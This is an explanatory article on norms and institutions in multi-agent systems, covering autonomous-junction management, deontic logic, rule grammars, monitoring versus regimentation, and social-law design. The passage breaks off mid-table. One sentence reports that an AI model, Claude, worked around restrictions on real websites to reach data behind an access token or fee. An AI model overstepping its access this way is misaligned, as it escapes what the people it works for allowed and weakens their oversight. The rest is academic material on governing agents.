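# Norms and institutions in multi-agent systems: checking that agents follow rules and coordinating them by institutional design

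## Agents, norms and institutions

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in one environment, each choosing its own actions to pursue its own goals. Different companies often build the agents, and no company can read or rewrite another's code. Researchers on norms and institutions study how a designer can still get orderly behaviour from such a system. They ask what rules to set, how to detect when an agent breaks one, how to respond, and whether anyone can establish beforehand that an agent will follow the rules.

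### Driverless cars at a junction

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, designed a junction without traffic lights where every car drives itself, and treated both the cars and the junction as agents. An approaching car "calls ahead", as Dresner (2008) puts it in *Extended Thesis Abstract for Doctoral Mentoring Program*, and asks a program called the intersection manager to reserve a block of space and time in the crossing. Under a first come, first served policy, the manager divides the crossing into an n × n grid of tiles and grants the request if no earlier reservation holds any tile at a time when the car would occupy it. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car has to slow down and ask again.

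The classic literature lists four properties that make something an agent, and Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, use them to compare older agents with recent ones. The car is autonomous (it runs without someone steering it and controls its own actions), reactive (it brakes when a pedestrian steps out), proactive (it sets off towards a goal on its own initiative) and socially able (it exchanges messages with the manager and with other cars). Autonomy causes most of the trouble at a junction, because the manager can refuse a reservation but cannot steer the car.

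Many researchers program such agents using the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. The car's beliefs are its possibly wrong or incomplete information about the world, such as that the crossing is fifty metres ahead or that the manager has not yet replied. Its desires are its goals, such as reaching the station. Its intentions are the goals it has committed to and the plans it is carrying out to achieve them.

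The programmer supplies the plans in advance, each with a trigger, a condition and some actions. In an example from *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022), the trigger is a potential collision, the condition is a belief that there is a pedestrian ahead, and the action is to check for a safe gap. The car repeatedly updates its beliefs, looks for plans whose trigger has occurred and whose condition holds, picks one, and takes that plan's next action. Every action therefore traces back to a particular plan and particular beliefs, which is a large part of the model's appeal for anyone checking what the car will do.

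### Norms

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do, which the agent may be physically able to break. The junction needs all three kinds. An obligation requires a car that has entered the crossing to clear it before its reserved time runs out. A prohibition bars any car from entering without a reservation. A permission lets an ambulance on a call enter without one. Logicians write such rules in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission.

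Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, point out that a programmer can represent obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but that this does not seem to work for permissions. The ambulance's permission, for example, rules nothing out and matters only because it makes an exception to a prohibition.

Writing rules into a system as hard constraints leaves no way to specify what should follow if an agent breaks them anyway. Boella and colleagues quote the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa, who complained in 1993 that specifications usually have this problem because they just exclude illegal behaviour. If a car enters a junction without a reservation, for example, the system must specify whether the other cars should brake and which reservations the manager should cancel. Deontic logicians call a duty that arises from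 the breach of another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, and such a duty cannot be stated in a system that treats the breach as impossible. Boella and colleagues therefore define a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the explicit norms. Under their definition, the system also specifies how, and how far, the agents may change those norms.

The word "norm" also has a sense closer to sociology. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) look for norms in regularities of behaviour that a community maintains by reacting to those who conform and those who don't. These norms need not be written down. If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the same water source, that is not a norm, because the landscape explains it. Driving on a particular side of the road is a norm, since either side works equally well and different countries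 have settled on different ones. Where the law also requires it, keeping left is a norm in both senses. The rules of an engineered junction start out as written norms, and they become norms in the second sense only if the cars come to maintain them by reacting to each other's behaviour.

### Institutions and the facts they create

A written norm has no effect by itself, so an institution consists of norms and roles together with whatever states, monitors and enforces them. At the junction, the roles are ordinary car, emergency vehicle and manager. The manager's program states, monitors and enforces the norms through its cameras and message channel.

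The lecture slides *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (De Vos, 2025) give a more operational account, in which an institution is a set of rules that can describe which actions are correct or incorrect, what obligations agents acquire by acting correctly, and what sanctions follow incorrect action. The institution also keeps a running record, which the junction needs because whether a car may enter depends on what the manager granted ten seconds ago. An institution doesn't have to regulate everything an agent does. The junction has no rule about the car's cabin temperature, for example, though another institution might. De Vos stresses that an agent usually acts in several institutions at once, and their norms may conflict.

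Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum assume in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* that an institution has no access to its agents' internal states. It therefore has to work from the outside and cannot directly remove a conflict between an agent's goals and the institution's norms.

Some of an institution's rules define what counts as what, rather than telling anyone what to do. An example is "A confirmation from the manager counts as a reservation". The philosopher John Searle, in *Constitutive Rules*, separates regulative rules, which govern behaviour that already existed, from constitutive rules, which make new behaviour possible and create institutional facts. Vehicles crossed one another's paths before anyone regulated it, but no car could hold a reservation until a rule defined what a reservation was. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". The distinction is not sharp, since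 the rules of chess also regulate how people push pieces around a board, but engineers need both sorts of rule, and the regulative ones depend on the constitutive ones. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a norm on handling personal data, which nobody can implement until the institution has specified what counts as personal data. The word "enter" raises the same problem at the junction. If one manufacturer takes it to mean the front bumper crossing the line and another takes it to mean the front wheels, each can build cars that comply under its own reading, and the cars may still hit each other.

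### A barrier or a fine

To implement the prohibition on entering without a reservation, the designer could put a barrier across each approach that lifts only for a car that holds one. This is called regimentation, which makes violations impossible. The designer could instead leave the road open, mount a camera, and charge the owner of any car that enters unlawfully. This is called enforcement, which leaves violations possible but detects them and attaches a penalty, called a sanction. In software, the barrier corresponds to a guard, a program outside the agent that checks each action the agent proposes and can refuse it. The camera corresponds to a monitor, which observes behaviour and reports violations.

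Regimentation, which makes a rule impossible to break, is probably the right choice for a few critical rules. Grossi and colleagues remark that for the agent, a regimented norm "is just a fact", which it cannot disobey. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes this using a transition system, a model that lists the states a system can be in and the steps between them. Regimentation makes some paths through the model inaccessible, which reduces the agents' autonomy, while sanctions leave the paths open and discourage agents from taking them.

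There are several reasons to prefer the fine. According to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, and the usual mechanisms can prevent forbidden actions but cannot force obligatory ones. For example, a barrier can keep a car out of the crossing but cannot make a stalled car leave. King objects in the thesis *Governing Governance* (2017) that regimentation makes no allowance for circumstances in which an agent ought to break the rule, such as an emergency that requires driving faster than the speed limit. Our ambulance would be stuck behind the barrier if its request to the manager got lost. Regimentation can also be slow. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service in which the courier must wait while the addressee opens the parcel and confirms that the contents are intact. This would ensure that no one ended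 up with a damaged delivery, but the wait would make hardly anyone want to use the service.

Enforcement has a cost of its own, which is that it takes more rules. Besides the original norm, the institution needs a check norm (someone must inspect the camera footage) and a reaction norm (someone must issue the fine). Those are norms too, so whoever holds the job can break them. Grossi and colleagues write this compactly. Let S be the set of norms to implement, Regiment(S) the ones the designer makes unbreakable, and Enforce(X) the set X together with all the check and reaction norms for X. Then

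Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)).

Implementing a set of norms means removing those that agents cannot break and adding checks and reactions for the rest. The result is another set of norms, which also needs implementing. In human institutions this chain stops somewhere by convention, for instance at a supreme court whose rulings are final. For electronic institutions, Grossi and colleagues stopped it after one level, reasoning that the designer programs the enforcing agents and can assume that they do as programmed. They noted that this assumption would no longer hold if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. An institution that uses a language model bought from someone else for its monitoring is arguably in that position.

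Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, observes that sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. A car whose program weighs money against time will take a fine into account, but if the program has no representation of money, the fine can work only through the car's owner.

Ghoroghi adds a caution about blocking, drawn from heating systems. A guard can refuse a command that would overheat a room, yet the room may still drift past its limit for reasons the guard's model left out. Similarly, a guard at the junction can refuse the command to accelerate, and the car can still slide into the crossing on ice. Blocking a command therefore makes the forbidden outcome less likely but not impossible. Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to mix the two methods, regimenting a small number of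 norms and enforcing the others.

### Good rules, compliant agents and proofs

People who say a set of rules "works" may mean that the rules produce good outcomes, that a given agent complies with them, or that someone can prove compliance in advance. Evidence for one of these claims rarely supports another.

Whether agents obey a rule and whether the rule produces good outcomes need separate evidence. If a rule banned all cars from a crossing, any car could obey it, obedience would be easy to prove, and there would be no collisions there, but no car could get across. In simulation, Dresner and Stone's reservation scheme showed the potential to outperform traffic lights and stop signs significantly, but this result doesn't show whether a particular manufacturer's car would honour its reservations. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* describes a supervising program that evaluates the agents'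 behaviour against the current norms, separately takes in whether the system is meeting its overall objectives, and uses both to decide whether to revise the norms. If every car obeys and the traffic still jams, heavier fines won't help because the rules themselves are at fault.

Compliance depends on what an agent does, and it can change from day to day. Ghoroghi contrasts this with building regulations, where automated checking treats compliance as a property of a design document, to be verified once before construction. A program that makes decisions daily needs checking for as long as it runs. This is a practical need. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which the company's model Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, for example to reach data behind an access token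 or a fee.

Model checking can prove properties of an agent's program before it runs, by automatically searching all the states the program can reach. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) presents a BDI agent for a driverless car, written in the agent programming language Gwendolen, whose code a tool can check in this way. For the junction, one property to prove might be that the car never decides to enter while it believes it has no reservation. Proving this would be useful, but the property is about the car's beliefs. If a garbled message leads the car to believe in a reservation that the manager never granted, the car will enter unlawfully even though the proof is correct. Model checking also requires the program's code, which the manager doesn't have for strangers' cars, so it has to monitor or block those cars instead.

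### A short history

In 1992 Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, restrictions that a designer fixes in advance and builds into the agents. Later in the decade, researchers turned to structures outside the agents. Pablo Noriega's 1997 thesis began a line of work that used the fish auction in the Spanish town of Blanes as its case study, and by 2001 Esteva and colleagues were describing electronic institutions, in which software admits agents to defined roles and applies the norms to them. Boella and colleagues organised a symposium on normative multi-agent systems in April 2005, and their introduction the following year set out the field under that name. In 2012 Pitt and colleagues programmed such institutions with the principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom had found in long-lived arrangements for sharing common resources. These ideas returned with agents built on large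 language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In 2025 Bădică and colleagues observed that the norms of these agents are mostly contained in written instructions and in training, where it is practically impossible to know how the model interprets a word like "harm". They worried that developers were solving old problems again. By 2026 researchers had begun to rebuild the older mechanisms for language-model agents, including runtime enforcement and a public "governance graph" for agents that compete in simulated markets. Ghoroghi welcomes some of this work for reconnecting with the earlier theory, but complains that the rebuilt versions still lack its theorems about which combinations of incentives are possible, which took the original researchers thirty years to obtain.

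## Writing a rule that a machine can check

Suppose the junction's designers write this rule: "A car that has entered the crossing must clear it before its reserved time runs out, or else the manager must fine the car's owner." People can understand this as written, but before a program can check it against a log of positions and messages, someone must specify which cars to watch, when to start and stop watching, and what to do about a breach.

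### The parts of a rule

Crawford and Ostrom proposed a template for stating rules in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). It splits a rule into Attributes, Deontic, aIm, Conditions and Or else (ADICO). Siddiki, Brady and Frantz describe a revised version in *The Institutional Grammar* (2023). It divides the conditions into activation conditions, which determine when the rule applies, and execution constraints, which limit how or when the action takes place.

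| Part | What it specifies | In the junction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | who has to act | any car |
| Deontic | must, may or must not | must |
| Aim | the action | clear the crossing |
| Activation condition | when the rule starts to apply | once the car has entered |
| Execution constraint | how or when to act | before its reserved time runs out |
| Or else | what follows a breach | the manager must fine the owner |

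In Crawford and Ostrom's vocabulary, a statement needs all five parts to be a rule. If it lacks the "or else", it is a norm, and if it also lacks the deontic, it is a shared strategy, such as "cars slow down near the crossing". Researchers on multi-agent systems usually say "norm" whether or not there is a penalty.

The "or else" can be a complete statement with its own actor. Siddiki and colleagues analyse a regulation under which owners of wastewater treatment plants must submit a maintenance plan within one year, or else a government department will suspend the plant's licence. The department has the job of imposing the penalty, much as someone has the job of responding to a breach under Grossi and colleagues' reaction norm.

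Sorting the phrases still takes judgement. Siddiki and colleagues label "within one year" an activation condition. A program written to follow that label literally would stop checking after a year, which is when owners who never sent a plan first break the rule. A programmer would therefore have to treat the phrase as a deadline. Siddiki and colleagues also label the exception for exempted plants an activation condition in one version of the analysis and an execution constraint in another.

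### Obligation as a logical operator

Standard deontic logic adds to ordinary logic an operator O, read "it is obligatory that". To give it a meaning, logicians imagine a set of ideal worlds in which everyone does what they ought to do, and count Oφ as true if the statement φ holds in every one of them. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, define permission (P) and prohibition (F) from it in the usual way, where ¬ means "not":

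Pφ = ¬O¬φ

Fφ = O¬φ

An act is permitted if refraining from it is not obligatory, and forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory. The logic assumes that there is always at least one ideal world, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden (axiom D). The actual world need not be ideal, so an obligation can be breached. If c stands for "the car clears the crossing in time", a breach occurs when Oc and ¬c are both true.

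The trouble starts with the fine. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them so. He doesn't go. The junction rule has the same shape, with f for "the manager fines the owner":

1. The car ought to clear the crossing in time: Oc.
2. It ought to be that if the car clears in time, the manager does not fine the owner: O(c → ¬f).
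3. If the car does not clear in time, the manager ought to fine the owner: ¬c → Of.
4. The car does not clear in time: ¬c.

These four sentences are consistent in English, and none follows from the others, but they produce a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Lines 1 and 2 imply that every ideal world has a punctual car and no fine, so O¬f holds. Lines 3 and 4 imply Of. The manager is then obliged both to fine the owner and not to fine the owner, which axiom D rules out.

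Rewriting the lines doesn't solve the problem. If line 2 becomes c → O¬f, it follows from line 4 and adds nothing, because in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. If line 3 instead becomes O(¬c → f), it follows from line 1 alone, because no ideal world contains a late car. But O(¬c → ¬f) follows for the same reason, and that rule would excuse late cars.

The ideal worlds contain no late cars, so they don't show how a late car should be treated. This is a serious fault for anyone designing an institution, because an "or else" normally creates a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only when a rule is broken.

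### Conditions and exceptions

One repair is to use a separate operator for conditional duties. O(f | ¬c) means that the manager fines the owner in the best worlds where the car is late, even though none of those worlds is ideal. O(¬f | c) concerns the best worlds where the car is on time, so the two formulas no longer conflict.

The remaining difficulty is working out what the manager must do now. The car is late, so the facts imply that the manager must issue the fine. But the car ought to be punctual, and punctual cars ought not to be fined, so reasoning from the duties implies that the manager must not issue it. A logic that allows both inferences without restriction produces the contradiction again. For a penalty clause, the designer presumably wants the inference from the facts. Logicians are still refining such systems. José Carmo and Andrew Jones published a revision of their logic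 for contrary-to-duty obligations in 2022, and *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites it alongside Chisholm's article.

Another repair makes rules defeasible, so they hold by default but allow exceptions. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) does this with two kinds of "not". One means that there is explicit evidence against a statement, and the other means only that there is no evidence for it. A default duty then applies unless there is an explicit permission to do otherwise. For example, the ambulance's explicit permission to enter the junction overrides the default duty to stay out without a reservation.

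Standard deontic logic treats whatever isn't forbidden as permitted, so it cannot distinguish an explicit permission from the absence of a prohibition. An explicit permission gives the agent more than that absence does, but less than a right, which also obliges others not to obstruct the agent.

Soldà and colleagues also weaken axiom D. Their test case is the Gentle Murder paradox, in which a rule forbids killing but requires anyone who does kill to kill gently. Killing gently is killing, so the murderer has a duty to kill and a duty not to. Their logic lets the two duties coexist at any moment when the record shows whether the act took place, because by then one of them has been broken. This prevents a contradiction from making the rest of the reasoning useless, but it doesn't help an agent that faces both duties and has yet to act.

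### Deadlines

The operator O does not express when a duty must be met, so logicians combine it with temporal logic, whose operators include □ ("at every moment from now on") and ◇ ("at some moment from now on"). Soldà and colleagues distinguish three kinds of timed duty. A punctual obligation must be met at once, as when the manager orders a car to brake. A maintenance obligation must be met at every moment up to a deadline, such as a duty to keep the headlights on until the car leaves the crossing. An achievement obligation must be met at least once by a deadline, such as a duty to clear the crossing.

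Putting the whole timed statement inside O, the obvious way to write an achievement obligation, creates extra obligations. If it is obligatory that a car clears within ten seconds, the logic also makes it obligatory that the car clears within eleven and within twelve, because clearing within ten entails both. A car that takes twelve and a half seconds breaks all three obligations, and a program that counts breaches will fine the car's owner at least three times.

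Soldà and colleagues avoid this with a device they call a repeater. When the car enters, the program creates a marker and copies it forward from each moment to the next until the car clears or its time runs out. Only then does the program derive the obligation to clear, and it compares that obligation with the facts at the same moment. One entry therefore produces exactly one fulfilment or one violation. In a simplified version of their notation, the junction rule becomes

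□(enter → Achieve(clear, expiry))

□(Violated(clear) → Achieve(fine, month-end))

The top line creates a duty to clear by the expiry time whenever a car enters. The bottom line creates a duty to issue a fine by the end of the month whenever a car breaks that duty. "Violated" requires explicit evidence that the car failed to clear, so no fine follows if the camera fails and there is no record either way. The designer can also cancel a marker, for example when the manager orders every car to freeze because a pedestrian has stepped out.

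Because these rules are so expressive, testing whether a set of them is satisfiable needs, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with the size of the set. Soldà and colleagues identify a restricted form that covers all their examples and needs much less memory. It also translates into ordinary temporal logic, for which tools exist.

Their logic also covers only a single agent, so the formulas leave out the "who" of the ADICO template. They don't specify which agent has to act, such as the car that has to clear or the manager that has to issue the fine. Logics of "seeing to it that" (STIT) attach each action to the agent that brings it about, and *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds time and obligation to a STIT logic.

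Researchers have begun to apply these combinations to working AI systems. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) takes duties and prohibitions from an ethics review, a data-protection assessment and the EU AI Act and compiles them into constraints on how a study collects and models people's financial data. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith classify an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and run a model checker on the result. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

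### Turning events into institutional facts

The formula still doesn't connect the word "enter" to anything a camera can detect. A counts-as rule can make that connection by stating that, at this junction, the front bumper crossing the white line counts as entering. Soldà and colleagues show what such a rule has to do in a logic, using the example that a quarantine counts as a confinement. Anyone in quarantine is in confinement, and anyone with a duty to quarantine has a duty to be confined. Bans carry over in the opposite direction, so a ban on confinement is also a ban on quarantine. By the same reasoning, a ban on entering is also a ban on letting the bumper cross the line, which a manufacturer can program.

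Only some agents can create institutional facts. When the intersection manager sends "granted", a reservation exists, but the same message from a passing lorry creates no reservation, because only the manager's message counts as a grant. Researchers call the ability to create such facts institutional power, which differs from permission. The manager's rules may forbid it to grant two overlapping reservations, but if a bug makes it do so, both cars still hold reservations and the manager has broken a rule.

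Agents from different manufacturers also need to find out what purposes these facts serve. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, imagine a bookshop where making a transfer counts as paying. One agent has the goal "have a book" and a plan that calls for paying, so it can learn from the counts-as rule that a transfer will do. Another has the goal "get a book", but none of the institution's rules connects a goal worded that way to paying, so it cannot tell that a transfer would achieve its goal. They propose that the institution publish the purpose of each status as well as its name, in a shared knowledge base that agents can match against their own goals. They illustrate the proposal with scenarios but do not cover its implementation.

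### Checking two runs by hand

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, put these pieces together for robots that nobody designed with a particular institution in mind. In their formalism an institution is a tuple

I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

where the "arts" are artefacts, such as money or goods. A typical norm applies a qualifier such as *must*, *use* or *before* to one or more triples of role, action and artefact. For example, must(Buyer, Pay, PayForm) obliges the buyer to pay. None of this mentions a particular robot or object.

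The domain describes the physical setting. It lists the agents, objects and behaviours, which agent can perform which behaviour with which object, and the variables that change over time. A grounding links the institution to the domain by assigning agents to roles, behaviours to institutional actions and objects to artefacts. This is how the formalism expresses "counts as". For example, children organising a football match in a meadow ground the goalposts in two trees.

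A grounding is admissible if every role has the right number of agents and every agent can physically do what its role obliges it to do. Tomic and colleagues tested the formalism on a chasing game in which the runner must visit letters marked on the floor. One of their robots could drive to a given letter. The other could only follow someone, so it could be the catcher but not the runner. They let a child take over as runner by changing the grounding, without changing the rules.

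A trajectory records the value of every variable at every moment. The meaning of a norm is the set of trajectories that satisfy it, written norm, and a trajectory τ adheres to the institution if

τ ∈ norm for every norm in Norms.

The worked example is a sale in which a small robot called Nao buys a battery from a woman called Sally and pays in cash. Giving counts as paying when the buyer does it and as handing over goods when the seller does it.

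| Moment | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing happens | nothing happens |
| 2 | Nao holds out cash | Nao holds out cash |
| 3 | Sally takes the cash | Sally takes the cash |
| 4 | Sally gives Nao the battery | Sally gives Nao the cash |

Four *must* norms require the buyer to pay and to receive goods, and the seller to receive payment and to give goods. A *must* norm holds if the agent performs the required behaviour at least once. In run A, Nao, the buyer, gives at moments 2 and 3 and takes at moment 4, while Sally, the seller, takes at moment 3 and gives at moment 4, so all four hold. Four *use* norms require the right object each time an agent performs one of these behaviours. They also hold, because Nao pays with cash and Sally gives the battery as goods. The *before* norm requires the buyer to pay before receiving the goods. It holds because Nao finishes paying at moment 3 and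 receives the battery at moment 4. Run A also has one buyer and one seller, as the institution requires, so it adheres to the institution.

In run B, the *before* norm holds, and so do all the *must* norms, since their definition ignores the object. But Sally's act of handing over goods uses cash, and only the battery is grounded as goods. The norm use(Seller, GiveGoods, Goods) therefore fails, as does the matching norm for the buyer, so run B does not adhere. If the designer had written only the *must* norms, returning the customer's own money would have counted as a sale.

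The junction rule needs a similar pair of norms, one requiring the car to clear the crossing (*must*) and one requiring it to do so before the manager releases the reserved tiles (*before*). Suppose the manager releases them at moment 5. A car that clears at moment 4 satisfies both norms, and one that clears at moment 6 violates *before*. A car that stalls and never clears violates only *must*, because *before* only compares the times of events that happen.

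Adherence is all or nothing, so the definition is of little use once someone has broken a rule. A driverless car that clears late fails to adhere whether or not its owner pays the fine. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) later gave each norm a separate verdict: fulfilled, violated or neither. These verdicts are more useful for checking a run that is still in progress. For example, a shopper who has neither paid nor taken anything is in the neutral state with respect to "pay before taking".

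### What the formula leaves open

Ranking rules by priority doesn't always resolve conflicts between them. *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone invited to a party. Their mother, whose word has the highest priority, says not to drive if they drink. Their best friend, who comes next, says to drive everyone if they go. An acquaintance, who has the lowest priority, says to have a drink if they go.

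One standard procedure, called Greedy, repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition already holds, skipping any that would cause a conflict. The guest hasn't drunk anything yet, so the mother's rule doesn't apply. The friend's rule makes the guest drive, and the acquaintance's makes them drink. The mother's rule now applies but is skipped because it conflicts with driving, so the guest drinks and drives. Another procedure, called Reduction, starts from a candidate outcome, treats every rule triggered in it as unconditional, and checks whether applying those rules in order of priority gives the same outcome. Under Reduction, the guest drinks and doesn't drive. Neither procedure arrives at driving sober, which would break only the acquaintance's rule. Choosing a procedure therefore means deciding what the rules require. Instead of ranking rules, Louise Dennis and colleagues rank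 the outcomes to avoid.

Logic also cannot settle how vague terms apply, so people have to. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues note that a definition covering every case its writers foresaw can still fail in an unforeseen one. If a car drives out of the crossing but its roof box falls off in the middle, has it cleared the crossing? They use fuzzy logic to give a case a degree of membership in a legal category, and formal argumentation to weigh rival interpretations. This lets a program represent the doubt, but someone still has to supply the degrees of membership.

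Even with clear terms and no conflicts, the formula may not match what its author meant. The two versions of the junction rule above give different results for a car that clears the junction at exactly the moment its time expires. The car has met its obligation in Soldà and colleagues' logic, but it has broken the rule under Tomic and colleagues' *before*, which requires one time to be strictly earlier than the other. The English sentence probably supports the strict reading, though its author may never have considered the case.

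Priya and Rao provide a more consequential example. They wrote five properties for COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and tested them against recorded decisions using a theorem prover called Z3. They report that COMPAS fails three. One of these forbids the system to label people as likely reoffenders "based on sensitive attributes", and the formula is

¬P(η → σ)

Here η holds if the data list the person as African-American, and σ holds if the person's risk score is 5 or more. By Priya and Rao's definition of P, this is equivalent to O(η ∧ ¬σ), where ∧ means "and". It requires every person to be African-American and to have a low score, so a dataset that includes anyone else fails, however fair the software. The property meant to protect people without prior offences has the same fault, since it requires everyone to have a clean record. These two reported failures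 are therefore not evidence for or against the fairness of COMPAS.

Replacing the arrow with "and" would not fix the formula, because the formula would then ban all high scores for African-American defendants. Whether a decision is "based on" race depends on what the software would have decided if the same person had been of another race. Priya and Rao define counterfactual fairness in roughly those terms, but their test uses recorded decisions instead of running the model, and the records contain only the decision made about each person given their actual race.

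## Rules designed before the agents run

A designer who can write a rule precisely still has to decide which rules to adopt. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) treats this as a problem to solve at design time. One of its examples is a plan to put about a hundred mobile robots into a building at Stanford, with different members of the department programming different robots. Nobody could plan for all the robots at once. If the robots instead handled each encounter as it arose, they might overwhelm a central controller with requests or have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that every programmer adopt restrictions, which they called social laws, such as "keep to the right of the path". This rule excludes some routes, but it prevents head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

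A traffic law can prevent collisions and still make robots travel much further than necessary. A simple law sends every robot round an n × n grid along one fixed, snaking loop. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but a robot may have to go round the whole grid, about n² steps, to reach a nearby spot. A better law assumes that robots can sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a network of one-way lanes over the grid and gives priority at each junction to whichever robot arrived first. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps under this law.

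### Finding a useful law

Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids the action a in every state where the condition φ holds. For the junction, a could be "enter" and φ could be "another car is inside". The designer also chooses a set F of focal states, which are the states an agent may need to move between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a lawful plan that reaches s₂ whatever the other agents lawfully do. Given the agents' states and actions and the set F, the design problem is to find a useful law or report that none exists.

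Every prohibition makes the other agents more predictable but removes an action that an agent might need. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a law that balances these two effects is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle, into a search for a useful law, so a fast method for finding useful laws would also solve 3-SAT fast. Solving 3-SAT means setting each of many variables to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x or y or not-z", is satisfied. In the translation, an agent has to pass through a row of states, one for each clause, and it can get past this example clause by taking action x, action y or action not-z. But action x works only if the law forbids action not-x, much as driving on the left is safe only where the law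 forbids driving on the right. Designing the law therefore means choosing true or false for each variable, and a choice that lets the agent past one clause may block it at another.

The problem's difficulty matters less because the designer needs to solve it only once. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found that it becomes tractable for agents made of a few components, such as a robot's position and the position of its arm, if only a few laws affect each component.

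### Choosing among useful laws

There may be many useful laws. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) preferred those that constrain the agents least, because these leave an agent the most room to adapt when its abilities or goals change.

*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) describes three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. Assigning each factory its own day takes six bans, two per factory, but banning a different factory each day takes only three and protects the fish just as well. In the paper's model, a law is useful exactly when it bans at least one action in every outcome the designer wants to avoid. Finding the smallest such law is NP-hard even when the agents act only once, but the task is equivalent to a well-studied graph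 problem, so designers can use existing algorithms to find approximate answers.

Shi and Naumov also consider weaker laws that leave room for negotiation. Suppose the law bans only the first factory from dumping, and only on the first day. The fish can still die, but if they do, at least one factory can be held responsible because it either broke the law or passed up a lawful action that would have saved them. That may be enough for a river that can recover, but it would be a poor standard for car crashes.

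Counting bans ignores how much each one reduces the agents' rewards. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, measure this effect in settings with chance and rewards. They first compute E, the reward an agent could expect under the law if the other agents kept to some default behaviour, such as standing still. They then find α, the fraction of E that the law guarantees the agent when every agent follows the plan that would be best for it if the others kept to their default behaviour.

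Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a speed limit of 10 miles per hour, which gives a high α and a low E. If E is 20 and α is 0.95, the guarantee is 19. If a looser limit raised E to 50 and lowered α to 0.6, the guarantee would be 30, so the looser limit would be better for that agent even though the cars would get in each other's way more. They compute α by solving a series of single-agent planning problems, which are much smaller than the full problem. So far they have tested the method only on toy environments.

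### Rules as forbidden transitions

A useful law lets each agent reach its own goals, but a designer may also have objectives for the system as a whole. Logicians therefore developed a version in which the designer can state any objective as a temporal formula. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) starts from a transition system K with a set R of possible steps between states. A normative system η is the subset of R that the rules forbid. Deleting those steps from K gives a smaller transition system, K † η, which describes what happens if everyone obeys.

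They require every state to keep at least one outgoing step:

for every state s there is a state s′ such that (s, s′) ∈ R \ η.

This excludes rules that would leave the agents with no lawful way to continue.

The objectives are formulas of computation tree logic (CTL), which puts A ("in every possible future") or E ("in at least one possible future") in front of the temporal operators □ and ◇. For example, A□¬crash means that no possible future contains a crash. The designer runs a model checker on K and then on K † η to see what difference the rules make. Deleting steps cannot falsify a formula that makes claims only about every future, but it can falsify a claim that some future exists, because the rules may have removed that future. After adding a safety rule, the designer therefore has to check again that the agents can still reach their goals.

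### Two cars at a junction

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, discuss two trains that share a single-track tunnel. The same model works for an eastbound and a westbound car that share a crossing. Each car is away, waiting or inside, which gives nine joint states. At every step, each car either stays put or moves from away to waiting, waiting to inside, or inside to away. State 8 is a collision, after which nothing happens.

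| State | Eastbound car | Westbound car | Next states without rules | With safety rules | With progress rules as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | away | away | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 3, 5 |
| 1 | away | waiting | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2, 6 |
| 2 | away | inside | 0, 2, 3, 6 | 0, 2, 3, 6 | 0, 3 |
| 3 | waiting | away | 3, 4, 5, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 7 | 4, 7 |
| 4 | inside | away | 0, 1, 4, 7 | 0, 1, 4, 7 | 0, 1 |
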